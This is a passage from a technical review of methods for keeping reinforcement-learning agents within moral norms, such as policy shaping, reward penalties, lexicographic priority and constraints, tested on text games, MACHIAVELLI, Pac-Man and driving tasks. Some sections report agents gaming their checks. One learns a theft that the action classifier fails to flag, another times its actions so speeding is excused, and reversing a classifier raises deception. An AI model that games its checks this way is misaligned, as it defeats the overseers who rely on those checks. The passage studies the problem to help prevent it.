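CALM's softmax makes the size of the penalty especially important. Suppose ten commands have the same Q-value and one of them is a violation. Without a penalty, the agent picks the violation 10% of the time. Once the agent has fully learned a penalty of 0.5, it still picks the violation 6.3% of the time, whereas a penalty of 10 lowers this to 0.0005%. So even with perfect labels and perfect learning, the 0.5 penalty was unlikely to match the 0.13 of policy shaping. It still reduced immorality by 60%, more than this example suggests. One likely reason is that after the game rejects a command as nonsense, the agent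 takes the command with the highest Q-value instead of using the softmax.

The 0.5-point penalty is also small compared with the games' rewards, so a violation that earns one point still gains the agent half a point. A penalty of 10, by contrast, is about a third of the agent's score in a test on *Zork I*.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried only one strength of each penalty. A fair test would vary both over the same range and compare immorality at the same level of completion. A larger reward penalty might not have done as well as policy shaping, since the NormGym agents spent more than half their steps waiting when the penalty for a violation was 20.

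The researchers acknowledge that a reward penalty has one advantage over policy shaping, which is that the score can take into account what the action caused. Policy shaping needs a label before the agent acts, and perfect advance labels are unlikely to exist outside games whose source code is available. *Ethics in Action*, a later paper on text adventures, also objects that fixed scores for single actions ignore the moral value of future states. It adds a constraint to the learning objective instead.

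### Scores without a threshold

It might seem wasteful to reduce the classifier's score to a yes or no. The researchers also tried subtracting 10 times the score $p$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10\,p(a)$$

This resulted in higher immorality (2.42 instead of 1.90) and lower completion (3.08% instead of 3.64%). Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the classifier's scores.

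Suppose the classifier scores opening a mailbox at 0.05, walking north at 0.25 and attacking a stranger at 0.45. With the threshold, only the attack loses 10 points. Without it, the three actions lose 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 points. Noise in the scores now puts walking north 2 points behind opening the mailbox, which multiplies the odds that the agent opens the mailbox rather than walking north by 7.4, although neither action raises a moral question. The attack is only 2 points behind walking north, instead of 10. The agent therefore plays worse and has less reason to avoid the attack.

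A smaller multiplier would reduce the effect of the noise but also weaken the penalty for real violations. The threshold avoids this tradeoff but makes the penalty jump abruptly, from zero at a score of 0.38 to 10 points at 0.40.

The choice of classifier also affects which violations remain. The researchers tried a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is, and flagged actions with low estimates. Average immorality was higher than with the original classifier, at 2.44, but the most serious violations were rarer, and their average contribution to the score fell from 0.054 to 0.040.

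### Fewer harmful commands to choose from

Ammanabrolu and colleagues applied the moral judgement earlier, when the language model proposes commands. Their agent, GALAD, relies on Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters that learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Delphi estimated how likely each command in a set of game transcripts was to be bad. The researchers then trained a small command generator on the transcripts and weighted each example by

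$$1 - P(\text{bad} \mid \text{context}, \text{command})$$

A command that Delphi rated 90% likely to be bad thus counted a tenth as much as a harmless one. The resulting generator seldom proposes harmful commands, and the agent learns Q-values for the proposed commands from the game's reward alone.

GALAD performed 4% better on the task than the best earlier agents and committed 25% fewer harmful acts than agents that used other alignment methods. Some of the improvement may come from Delphi's better judgements rather than from filtering commands early. Filtering early also takes little compute, because the generator is about a hundredth of Delphi's size and the agent never has to query Delphi while playing. However, a designer who wants different norms has to retrain the generator.

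### An artificial conscience

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, avoids the difficulty of typing commands that an Infocom game understands. In its 134 interactive stories, which contain more than 572,000 scenes, the player picks from a list of written options. Labels mark 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, stealing and killing, as well as gains in power and harm to other characters' well-being. The benchmark reports violations relative to a random agent, whose score is 100, and points as a percentage of those available in each game.

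One of the benchmark's agents has an "artificial conscience" throughout training. A language model scores each option for immorality, harm to well-being and power-seeking, and the agent subtracts a penalty from the option's Q-value for each score above its threshold. This is the same policy shaping used in the Infocom games, but with three penalties instead of one.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained such an agent on each of ten games, with penalties of 1, 1 and 2. On average, it earned 27.65% of the points and committed 106 violations, while an agent without a conscience earned 29.67% and committed 162. The agent with penalties therefore earned 7% fewer points than the one without a conscience, and its excess of violations over the random agent was about nine tenths smaller.

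This is better evidence for policy shaping than the Infocom results, because points and norms actually conflict here. The ordinary agent commits 62% more violations than the random one, so learning to earn points evidently involves learning to break norms. But the experiment has no agent with a reward penalty, so it cannot show whether a weighted sum would have done as well.

### Shaping an agent after training

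The conscience-trained agent needs hours of training for each game and must be retrained whenever the norms change. Mujtaba and colleagues proposed test-time shaping in November 2025 to avoid this. They keep the ordinary agent and use the averaging rule, which gives weight $\alpha$ to a classifier's preferences and $1-\alpha$ to the agent's policy. Each classifier favours the options least likely to show one unwanted attribute, such as killing or deception. They tested the agents on ten games in which the various attributes were well represented, running each agent ten times per game, and trained the classifiers on other games in the benchmark.

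| Agent | Points | Total violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 29.67 | 162 | 164 |
| Conscience-trained | 27.65 | 106 | 106 |
| Test-time shaping, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Test-time shaping, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Test-time shaping, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 13.0 | 96 | 90 |
| Test-time shaping, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

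Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that test-time shaping aligns agents better than training with a conscience, but the totals give this claim little support. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the shaped agent commits as many violations as the conscience-trained agent and scores about 8 points less. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it commits 6 fewer violations in total but earns only 15.6 points, about half the ordinary agent's score. The ordinary agent scores 17.7 points more than random play. Shaping at $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps a fifth of that gain, while the conscience-trained agent keeps 89%.

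The researchers emphasise that $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers violations by 62 points. Replacing the trained agent with a random one would lower them by the same amount. A useful control would mix the ordinary policy with random choices in equal parts to show how much of the improvement comes from the classifier and how much from the agent pursuing the task less strongly.

They also applied test-time shaping to the conscience-trained agent. At $\alpha = 0.2$, its points dropped from 27.65 to 18.3, while its violations fell only from 106 to 104. A small amount of interference can evidently disrupt a trained policy, perhaps by leading the agent into scenes where its usual plan no longer works.

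### Ten agents behind one total

The total of 100 at $\alpha = 0.5$ is an average over ten agents, each shaped to avoid one kind of violation. Each agent's total includes violations of every kind. If an agent shaped to avoid killing avoids it by lying, the lies still count towards its total.

For individual attributes, the researchers report results for the agent that targets each attribute, and their claim here is much stronger. The table shows six of the ten kinds of violation.

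| Violation | Ordinary agent | Conscience-trained | Agent shaped against it, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Agent shaped against it, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intending harm | 172 | 114 | 75 | 47 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 | 65 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 105 | 84 | 76 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 93 | 71 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 121 | 100 | 90 |
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 101 | 50 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the shaped agents score lower than the conscience-trained agent on all ten violations, though the difference for killing is negligible. A designer who cares most about one violation can therefore reduce it without retraining. The comparison still favours the shaped agents, because each has to avoid only one violation while the conscience-trained agent tries to avoid all ten. Some of the numbers are also uncertain, since the paper gives 85 for physical harm at $\alpha = 0.5$ in one table and 104 in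 another.

Avoiding one violation can make another more likely. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that killed less and caused less physical harm tended to deceive and spy more. They explain that in these stories, the alternative to a serious wrong is often a milder one. Lying instead of killing is an improvement, but it doesn't lower the total number of violations because each counts as one.

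The agent loses some points because of the classifiers' errors. The classifiers find about 90% of the options that have the attribute, but they raise many false alarms because such options are rare. For killing, the published accuracy figures imply that only about 11% of the flagged options involve a killing. The researchers accept the false alarms because they make the agent more cautious, but the agent also loses points when the classifier wrongly flags the option that advances the story.

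Better classifiers would not solve the whole problem. Agents that used the benchmark's own labels to minimise one attribute at a time earned 13.1 points, barely more than the random agent, and their total violations were still 82.

The same method can increase violations. Reversing the classifier's preferences and setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 raised the conscience-trained agent's deception score from 98 to 162. Whoever controls the classifier can thus undo the norms an agent learned in training, without access to the training process.

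### Scores for five moral foundations

A single immorality score does not show which norm an action breaks. Sagar (2026), in *Patronus*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used five scores from moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology. It divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and each has an opposite, such as harm for care and cheating for fairness. The agent re-ranks actions by

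$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\big(\text{vice}_i(a) - \text{virtue}_i(a)\big)$$

Each vice or virtue has a value of 0 or 1, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If all five weights are 0.2, harm lowers an action's score by 2 and care raises it by 2.

Sagar tested the method on five of the Infocom games, with 10,000 training steps. The table shows each agent's vices divided by its completion percentage, so an agent doesn't get credit for making less progress.

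| Agent | Completion | Vices per percent completed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (CALM) | 6.55% | 0.09 |
| Policy shaping with the 2021 classifier | 5.00% | 0.10 |
| Policy shaping with five foundations | 6.29% | 0.03 |

The 2021 method did no better than the baseline by this measure. This is not very surprising, because policy shaping had lowered average immorality by only 16% in the 2021 results for the same five games. The five-foundation agent's advantage is hard to interpret because its scores came from the same labels that Sagar used to count vices. A language model, Qwen3-14B, had assigned these labels in advance to the annotated events in the games, whereas the older method had only a classifier that read each command. The difference between the two agents therefore resembles the difference between perfect labels and a classifier in the 2021 study, and it does not show that five scores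 work better than one.

The labels contain many errors. Sagar checked 150 of them, agreed completely with 71% and considered 19% entirely wrong. Three runs of the language model had given the same labels almost every time, so consistency between runs was a poor indicator of accuracy.

In *Enchanter*, the game stops a player who tries to enter a dangerous area and prints a warning. The language model mislabelled this event as an act of care, so the formula made walking towards the danger more attractive, and the agents collected large amounts of "virtue" this way. Excluding *Enchanter*, virtue was close to zero for every method. As with the clerk who helps customers forever and never delivers the parcel, the problem is a repeatable bonus for good behaviour, which can distort re-ranking just as it distorts a weighted sum.

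The separate weights gave some control over which kind of norm the agent followed. Sagar took three sets of weights from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The agent with the liberal weights, which put the most emphasis on care, did the least harm, and the agent with the conservative weights did the most. The difference in harm was small (0.79 against 0.88), and cheating did not vary with the weights in the same way. Most of the labels concerned harm, while loyalty and authority hardly appeared in the games.

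In an earlier bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, Lubbers (2023) tried extreme weights in one game, *Suspect*. An agent that put a weight of 100,000 on moral actions but still counted the game's reward made some progress. An agent that considered only morality got stuck repeating actions, as did two agents that sought out immoral actions. An agent that ignored morality completed about 7% of the game, while agents with the more usual weight of 10 completed at most 3%. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but they suggest that the weight in policy shaping also needs tuning.

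### Language models in the same games

The agents in most of these experiments are small networks that learn one game at a time, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models on the same 25 Infocom games. The models had up to 500 steps and could return to earlier points. They played once without help and once with the official hint booklets.

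| Model | Progress, no hints | Progress with hints | Harm, no hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2021 ones because progress counts the milestones needed to finish a game instead of its points, and harm adds up over longer episodes. But models that reach a third or more of the milestones meet many more scenes where the game rewards a violation, so the conflict between task and norm is no longer mostly hypothetical. Differences in progress also don't fully explain differences in harm. In the table, Grok 4 and o3 got about equally far without hints, but Grok 4 did over 60% more harm.

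Researchers now use these games mainly to compare how language models behave without a second score to guide them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index from late 2025 that averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and one of harm in the Infocom games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 33.6 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the accompanying text capability tests but only ninth on the risk index.

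Newer benchmarks replace fictional crimes with rules that apply to office work. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) derives 847 rules from data protection law, the EU AI Act and security standards, and builds 4,128 scenarios with simulated databases and file systems. It measures whether agents under pressure to finish a task break the rules to succeed. Written rules reduce disagreement over moral labels, although somebody still has to decide how serious each breach is.

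*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests, from a test on MACHIAVELLI, that an agent can be steered without losing half its points. Its method uses overseers that score each action from 0 to 10. In one game, *Pendragon Rising*, the method lowered violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. The method's default action in each scene was the one with the fewest violations under the benchmark's own labelling scheme, an advantage that a deployed agent would lack.

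## Consequences that a step-by-step ranking misses

Policy shaping changes which action an agent takes at the current step, but the agent still uses the task reward to estimate what follows. That estimate can depend on a later action that policy shaping will rule out.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, each of which locks behind the agent. The left room holds a prize of 10 that the agent can only steal, and the right room holds a prize of 6 that it can earn honestly. It can also leave either room empty-handed, for a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted. Re-ranking bans any action the classifier flags, and the classifier flags the theft but not the opening of either door.

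An agent trained on the task reward alone has a Q-value of 10 for the left door and 6 for the right. Re-ranking doesn't change that order, so the agent goes left. Once inside, it can't steal the prize or go back, so it ends with nothing. It could have earned 6 behind the right door, also without breaking a norm.

The agent can also break a norm and still fail at its task. Suppose the only way out of the left room without the prize is to lie to a guard. The classifier scores the theft at −3 and the lie at −1, and re-ranking adds 6 times the score to each Q-value. The theft drops from 10 to −8 and the lie from 0 to −6, so the agent lies and leaves without the prize. Al Nahian and colleagues feared this outcome from adding rewards, yet an agent that exactly maximises the weighted sum would never choose it. That agent would steal if the weight were below 1.33 and take the right door if it were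 higher.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a milder case. A self-driving car's route crosses private land that the car is not allowed to enter. If a filter stops the car only when it reaches the land, the car has to turn back and find another road, although it could have taken a permitted one from the start.

### The next action that an update assumes

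Re-ranking during training repairs the two-door problem only if the agent's updates take the re-ranking into account. Each update moves a Q-value towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. There are two ways to calculate this target, where $\pi'$ is the re-ranked policy:

| | Unshaped target | Shaped target |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | $r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi'(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$ |
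| Assumed next action | The best one for the task | The one the agent will take after re-ranking |
| Value of the left door | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the right door | 6 | 6 |

Ordinary Q-learning uses the unshaped target, so it values the left door as if the agent were about to steal, even if re-ranking prevents the theft every time. Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that when any system alters an agent's chosen actions, the policy that solves the Q-learning equations is the one that would be optimal if nothing altered them. With the shaped target, the agent learns the true value of each action given that re-ranking will continue.

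SARSA normally computes its target from the next action chosen after re-ranking, but Langlois and Everitt point out that a programmer can also make it use an action drawn from the policy before re-ranking. That version ignores re-ranking, as Q-learning does.

A ban that holds from the first step of training can hide the problem. If the agent never steals and its Q-values start at 0, they never reflect the 10 that theft earns, so even Q-learning rates the right door higher. The problem returns if the agent occasionally steals, either through random exploration or because the penalty is too weak to act as a ban. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for stealing passes 6 after nine thefts, and the estimate for the left door then rises with it.

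The shaped target can't make up for weak re-ranking. If the agent still steals with probability $p$ after entering the left room, the left door is worth $10p$, and the agent chooses it whenever $p$ is above 0.6.

Learning the effects of re-ranking also has a drawback, because the agent then benefits from finding the classifier's errors. Suppose a third door leads to another stolen prize, worth 9, but this theft is described as "He picked up the vase", which the classifier doesn't flag. With the shaped target, the agent learns to take the third door. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions. They therefore see an advantage in algorithms that ignore changes to the agent's actions, because an agent that doesn't account for interruptions has no reason to avoid them.

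### Harm that follows a blameless action

Harm can occur even when a classifier would flag none of the agent's actions. For example, the post office clerk might mop the floor, and three steps later a customer slips on the wet tiles. The classifier would not flag "He mopped the floor" or the descriptions of what the clerk does next, so re-ranking changes nothing. The shaped target doesn't help either, because there is no blocked action to account for.

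A penalty in the reward can deal with this case. If the designer subtracts 1 when the customer falls, the penalty lowers the return of earlier actions. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it lowers the Q-value of mopping by 0.86 if a customer slips every time. The clerk can then learn to mop after closing. To detect the fall, the classifier would have to take descriptions of events as input, as well as descriptions of the clerk's own actions.

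In the University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) makes a related objection to supervisors that approve or reject one action at a time. Such a supervisor may permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. It would also stop the agent from committing a small violation now to avoid a worse one later, which the agent should do in some situations.

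### A value function for violations

A designer can keep the two rewards apart and still look ahead by giving the agent two sets of Q-values. One set, $Q_R$, estimates the task return as usual. The other, $Q_V$, estimates the violations still to come:

$$Q_V(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[v_t + \gamma v_{t+1} + \gamma^2 v_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

Here $v_t$ is −1 if the agent commits a violation at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$, and among those it takes the one with the highest $Q_R$. This strict priority rule is called lexicographic selection because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are equal.

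Alcaraz gives the example of a taxi that has spotted a customer on a city street with a 50 km/h speed limit. Stopping on the road has a task value of 100, and driving on to a parking space at 70 km/h has a value of 80, but each involves one violation. Driving to the parking space at 50 km/h has a value of 60, and doing so at 30 km/h has a value of 40, both without a violation. Under strict priority, the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

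This method doesn't convert violations into task reward, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Neufeld proves that changing the penalty from 1 to 5, for example, multiplies every policy's violation value by five, so the same policies still rank highest. But the proof only holds if every violation has the same penalty. If a lie counts for less than a theft, someone has to decide how many lies are as bad as one theft.

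Strict priority alone doesn't solve the two-door problem either. If the agent learns $Q_V$ and $Q_R$ with two independent Q-learning updates, the two values are based on different future actions. The left door gets a $Q_V$ of 0, because the agent could leave without stealing, and a $Q_R$ of 10, because it could steal. The right door gets 0 and 6. The doors tie on violations and the left one has the higher task value, so the agent goes left and again ends with nothing.

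Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by restricting the maximum in the task update:

$$Q_R(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_R(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A^*(s')} Q_R(s',a')\,\big]$$

The set $A^*(s')$ contains only the actions with the highest $Q_V$ in the next state. In the left room, the only such action is walking out, so the left door has a task value of 0 and the agent takes the right door. The rule is a form of the shaped target that uses learned violation values, rather than a classifier's score for one action, to determine what the agent will do next.

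### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Neufeld tested strict priority on a version of Pac-Man with a 5 × 3 grid, one ghost and 11 food pellets. Winning adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500 and each step subtracts 1. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, it can eat the ghost for another 200 points, but the norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent, and they count eating a ghost as eating a person. A theorem prover determines whether an action violates these written norms.

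The ordinary agent learned only from the game's points. The other two also learned violation values. One combined these with the task values in a weighted sum, and the other gave them strict priority over the task values. All three trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games, first freely and then with a filter that blocked forbidden actions.

| Agent | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
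|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Weighted sum | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Strict priority | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| Strict priority | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Adding the filter to the ordinary agent is policy shaping at test time, and the result resembles the two-door failure. The agent ate no ghosts, but its average score fell by 94%. It had probably learned to move into positions that are good only for a player who can eat the ghost. The same mechanism may explain some of the points the agents lost under test-time shaping in the MACHIAVELLI stories.

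The two agents that had learned about violations ate a sixth as many ghosts as the ordinary agent and won more often. Their scores were slightly lower only because of the bonus for eating ghosts. Without that bonus, the ordinary agent would average about 272 points and the other two about 405.

In this game, the weighted sum and strict priority led to the same policy, so keeping the rewards apart didn't improve the agent's behavior. This fits the theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a large enough weight produces the ethical policy. In practice, though, strict priority doesn't require anyone to find that weight.

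The best results came from adding the filter to an agent that had already learned to avoid violations. With the filter, this agent won more games than without it and ate one ghost in 1,000 games, in a collision just as it swallowed the power pellet. The filter did not hurt its play because the agent's plans hardly ever depended on actions the filter blocked.

### Tolerance is not an allowance

Strict priority lets the smallest difference in violations override any difference in task reward. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags honest work behind the right door 3% of the time. Earning the prize then has a $Q_V$ of −0.03 and leaving has a $Q_V$ of 0, so the agent leaves and gives up 6 points. Small errors in the learned values can have the same effect.

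Skalse and colleagues therefore keep every action whose $Q_V$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. They prove that their Q-learning method converges to the best policy under strict priority if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two action values, but designers usually can't know this gap in advance. They also prove that, for larger tolerances, the loss on the first objective is eventually at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a tolerance of 0.05, this limit is 1, which equals the loss from one whole violation at the first step.

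A person has to choose the tolerance, and the choice affects the agent's behaviour. In an example from Alcaraz, three actions have task values of 10, 15 and 20 and expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1. The agent picks the first action when the tolerance is 0, the second when it is 0.3 and the third when it is 1.

Alcaraz tested the method with a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid. The norms had exceptions, and a program weighed arguments from the taxi company and the police to decide whether an exception applied. After two million training steps, the strict agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In a version with different rewards, it earned the maximum of 140.5, also without a violation. On another map, an agent with a tolerance of 1 earned more than the strict agent by cutting across a pavement.

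The taxi got its perfect score in the second version by waiting until evening to collect its passenger. In the evening, the rules treated a taxi with a passenger as late and excused it for speeding, and an excused act doesn't count as a violation. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty in this version. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent that looks further ahead can do it more easily, because it can plan to be in a situation where the norm doesn't apply.

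A tolerance of 1 also doesn't limit the agent to one violation per episode. Suppose the agent passes through ten rooms, each with something to steal. In every room, stealing leads to only one more violation than not stealing, which is within the tolerance, so the agent steals ten times. This happens because the agent compares only future violations at each step, and the state doesn't record past ones.

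A fixed threshold, such as "at most one violation in total", has the same difficulty. Q-learning relies on an equation that builds the best value of a state from the best values of the states after it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains that this equation no longer holds with thresholds. A threshold of 0 avoids the problem of past violations, because there is no allowance to use up. A designer who wants to allow one violation can add the number of violations so far to the state, but the agent then has more states to learn about.

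Thresholds can also cause problems when the task is ranked first. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares. With discounting, only the last step before the goal has a value that meets the threshold, so the agent pursues only the goal and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every step meets the threshold, and the agent may never reach the goal.

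They propose training the policy directly and improving a less important objective only in directions that don't harm the more important ones. In a maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy with a 90% success rate when avoiding bad squares came first, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first.

Strict priority can also keep the agent from doing the task at all. Skalse and colleagues tested it in GridNav, a large grid with unsafe squares in which the agent has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. Over ten runs, their Q-learning agent was the safest agent tested but earned no reward. The random moves probably made any route to the goal slightly risky, and under strict priority no reward can outweigh even a slight risk.

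At a simulated road junction, the opposite happened. Every agent Skalse and colleagues tested collided about as often as one acting at random, but the agents still learned to earn more reward. They consider this a graceful failure, because the agent turns to the second objective when the first is too hard. For norms it is a bad way to fail, because an agent that can't learn to follow them pursues the task anyway.

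### A limit on violations

Another method is to state how many violations are acceptable. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its task return subject to a limit $d$ on a cost:

$$\max_\pi V_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C(\pi) \le d$$

The cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $V_C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the costs under policy $\pi$. A person has to choose $d$, which Berducci and Grosu (2022) argue is fairly intuitive in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In their tasks an episode ends at the first violation, so $V_C(\pi)$ is the probability of a failure, with later failures discounted.

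The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty, using a number $\lambda$ called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi) - d\big) = \big[V_R(\pi) - \lambda V_C(\pi)\big] + \lambda d$$

The last term is the same for every policy. For a given $\lambda$, the agent therefore maximises the sum in square brackets, which is the return from the reward $R - \lambda C$. This is a weighted sum with a normative reward of −1 for each violation and a weight of $\lambda$. The algorithm then adjusts the weight:

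$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Girgis and colleagues adjusted the reward weights for their car in this way, although the car still missed one of its targets. With a constraint, the designer chooses a limit instead of a weight, but the agent still learns from the sum of the two rewards.

Algorithms that enforce strict priority can also end up using a weighted sum. Skalse and colleagues' second group of algorithms trains the policy directly, and requires the first objective to stay close to the level it has reached while the agent improves the second. Each update then follows a linear combination of the objectives, with coefficients that change during training. In GridNav, two of these algorithms were about as safe as two that work with a limit, and earned more reward.

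In the two-door case, theft totals $10 - \lambda$ and honest work totals 6. If $d = 0$, the weight $\lambda$ rises until it passes 4, when the agent stops stealing and the weight stops changing. If $d = 0.05$, the best policy is to steal on one day in twenty and work honestly on the others, for an average of 6.2. Under a limit on the average, this policy ranks above never stealing.

No fixed weight reliably produces this mixture. Below 4 the agent always steals, above 4 it never does, and at exactly 4 it has no preference. Suppose the weight $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the agent learns the best policy for the new weight after each update. The weight passes 4 after 43 updates and then hovers around it. From then on, the agent steals in about one period out of twenty and works honestly in the rest. The average over these periods meets the limit, but under the final policy the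 agent either always steals or never does.

A limit of 0 works badly with an imperfect classifier. If the classifier flags honest work 3% of the time, honest work never meets the limit and the weight keeps rising. Once the weight is above 200, the agent's best option is to leave with nothing. The designer has to set the limit at least as high as the false-alarm rate, and any margin above that rate allows real thefts.

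If the agent can't satisfy all the norms at once, no policy meets every limit. Tercan and Prabhu suggest starting with the most important limit and adding the others in order of importance until no policy can meet them all. The designer then has to rank the norms as well as choose a limit for each.

### A reputation that recovers

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) makes the task reward depend on the agent's record. It distinguishes written rules, such as speed limits, from social norms that a model learns from examples of human behaviour. If the agent's chosen action would break a written rule, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The agent can break a social norm, but doing so damages its reputation.

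The reputation $w$ is a number between 0 and 1, and it changes after each action:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\big\{\,w_t + \alpha\,(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\;\; \delta_t\,\big\}$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures how well the latest action complied with the norms, from 0 to 1. A serious violation immediately lowers the reputation to 0, while good behaviour restores it slowly at first and then faster. $\alpha$ sets how fast the reputation recovers. With $\alpha = 10$, four compliant actions raise it from 0 to 0.001, then 0.012, 0.141 and 1.

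HAVA multiplies a positive task reward by $w$ and a negative one by $2 - w$, so a bad reputation makes gains smaller and losses larger. This avoids a flaw in Al Nahian and colleagues' multiplied rewards, where a negative score could turn a loss into a gain. The agent also receives its reputation as part of the state, so its value estimates can take past violations into account, which a tolerance applied at each step doesn't allow.

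Varys and colleagues use a grid to illustrate the effect of $\alpha$. Reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and walking on the lawn violates a social norm. The table gives the discounted return of three routes.

| $\alpha$ | Actions needed to recover | Across the lawn, worst offender | Across the lawn, lesser offender | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
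| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The route around the lawn becomes the best only when $\alpha$ falls to 1.2, so $\alpha$ determines how much the agent will give up to follow the norm. It is easier to set than many weights because lowering it further doesn't reduce the return of a route that breaks no norms, so the designer can lower it until the agent behaves well.

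If the theft in the two-door case breaks a social norm, it reduces the reputation to 0 at the same step as it earns the 10 points. The theft is then worth nothing, and the agent goes right at any value of $\alpha$. The result changes if the thief earns the points only by selling the prize four steps later. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reputation has recovered by then and the sale is worth 9.6, more than honest work. With $\alpha = 5$, the reputation is only 0.26 and the sale is worth 2.5, but a thief who can choose when to sell only has to wait one more step for the reputation to recover. Varys and colleagues therefore advise that, when rewards are rare, recovery should take as long as a whole well-behaved route.

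They also tested HAVA in a traffic simulator, where a car had to cross a busy junction and received more reward for driving faster. The social norms came from simulated human drivers, who took between 217 and 225 time steps to cross. Besides $\alpha$, the designers had to choose how far the car's speed could depart from the norms before its reputation fell to 0, which they set at 1 km/h. With $\alpha$ at 10 or 0.5, the car crossed in about 200 steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$, where reputation takes 45 compliant actions to recover, it took about 225.

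An agent with only the written rules accelerated abruptly and finished in 150 steps. An agent with only the learned norms took about 160 steps and drove through the junction without stopping, because it could trade a safety rule for speed as it could any other norm. The HAVA car's behaviour did not differ significantly from that of the simulated drivers ($p = 0.42$). This does not prove that they drive alike, and the simulated drivers came from the simulator's own traffic model.
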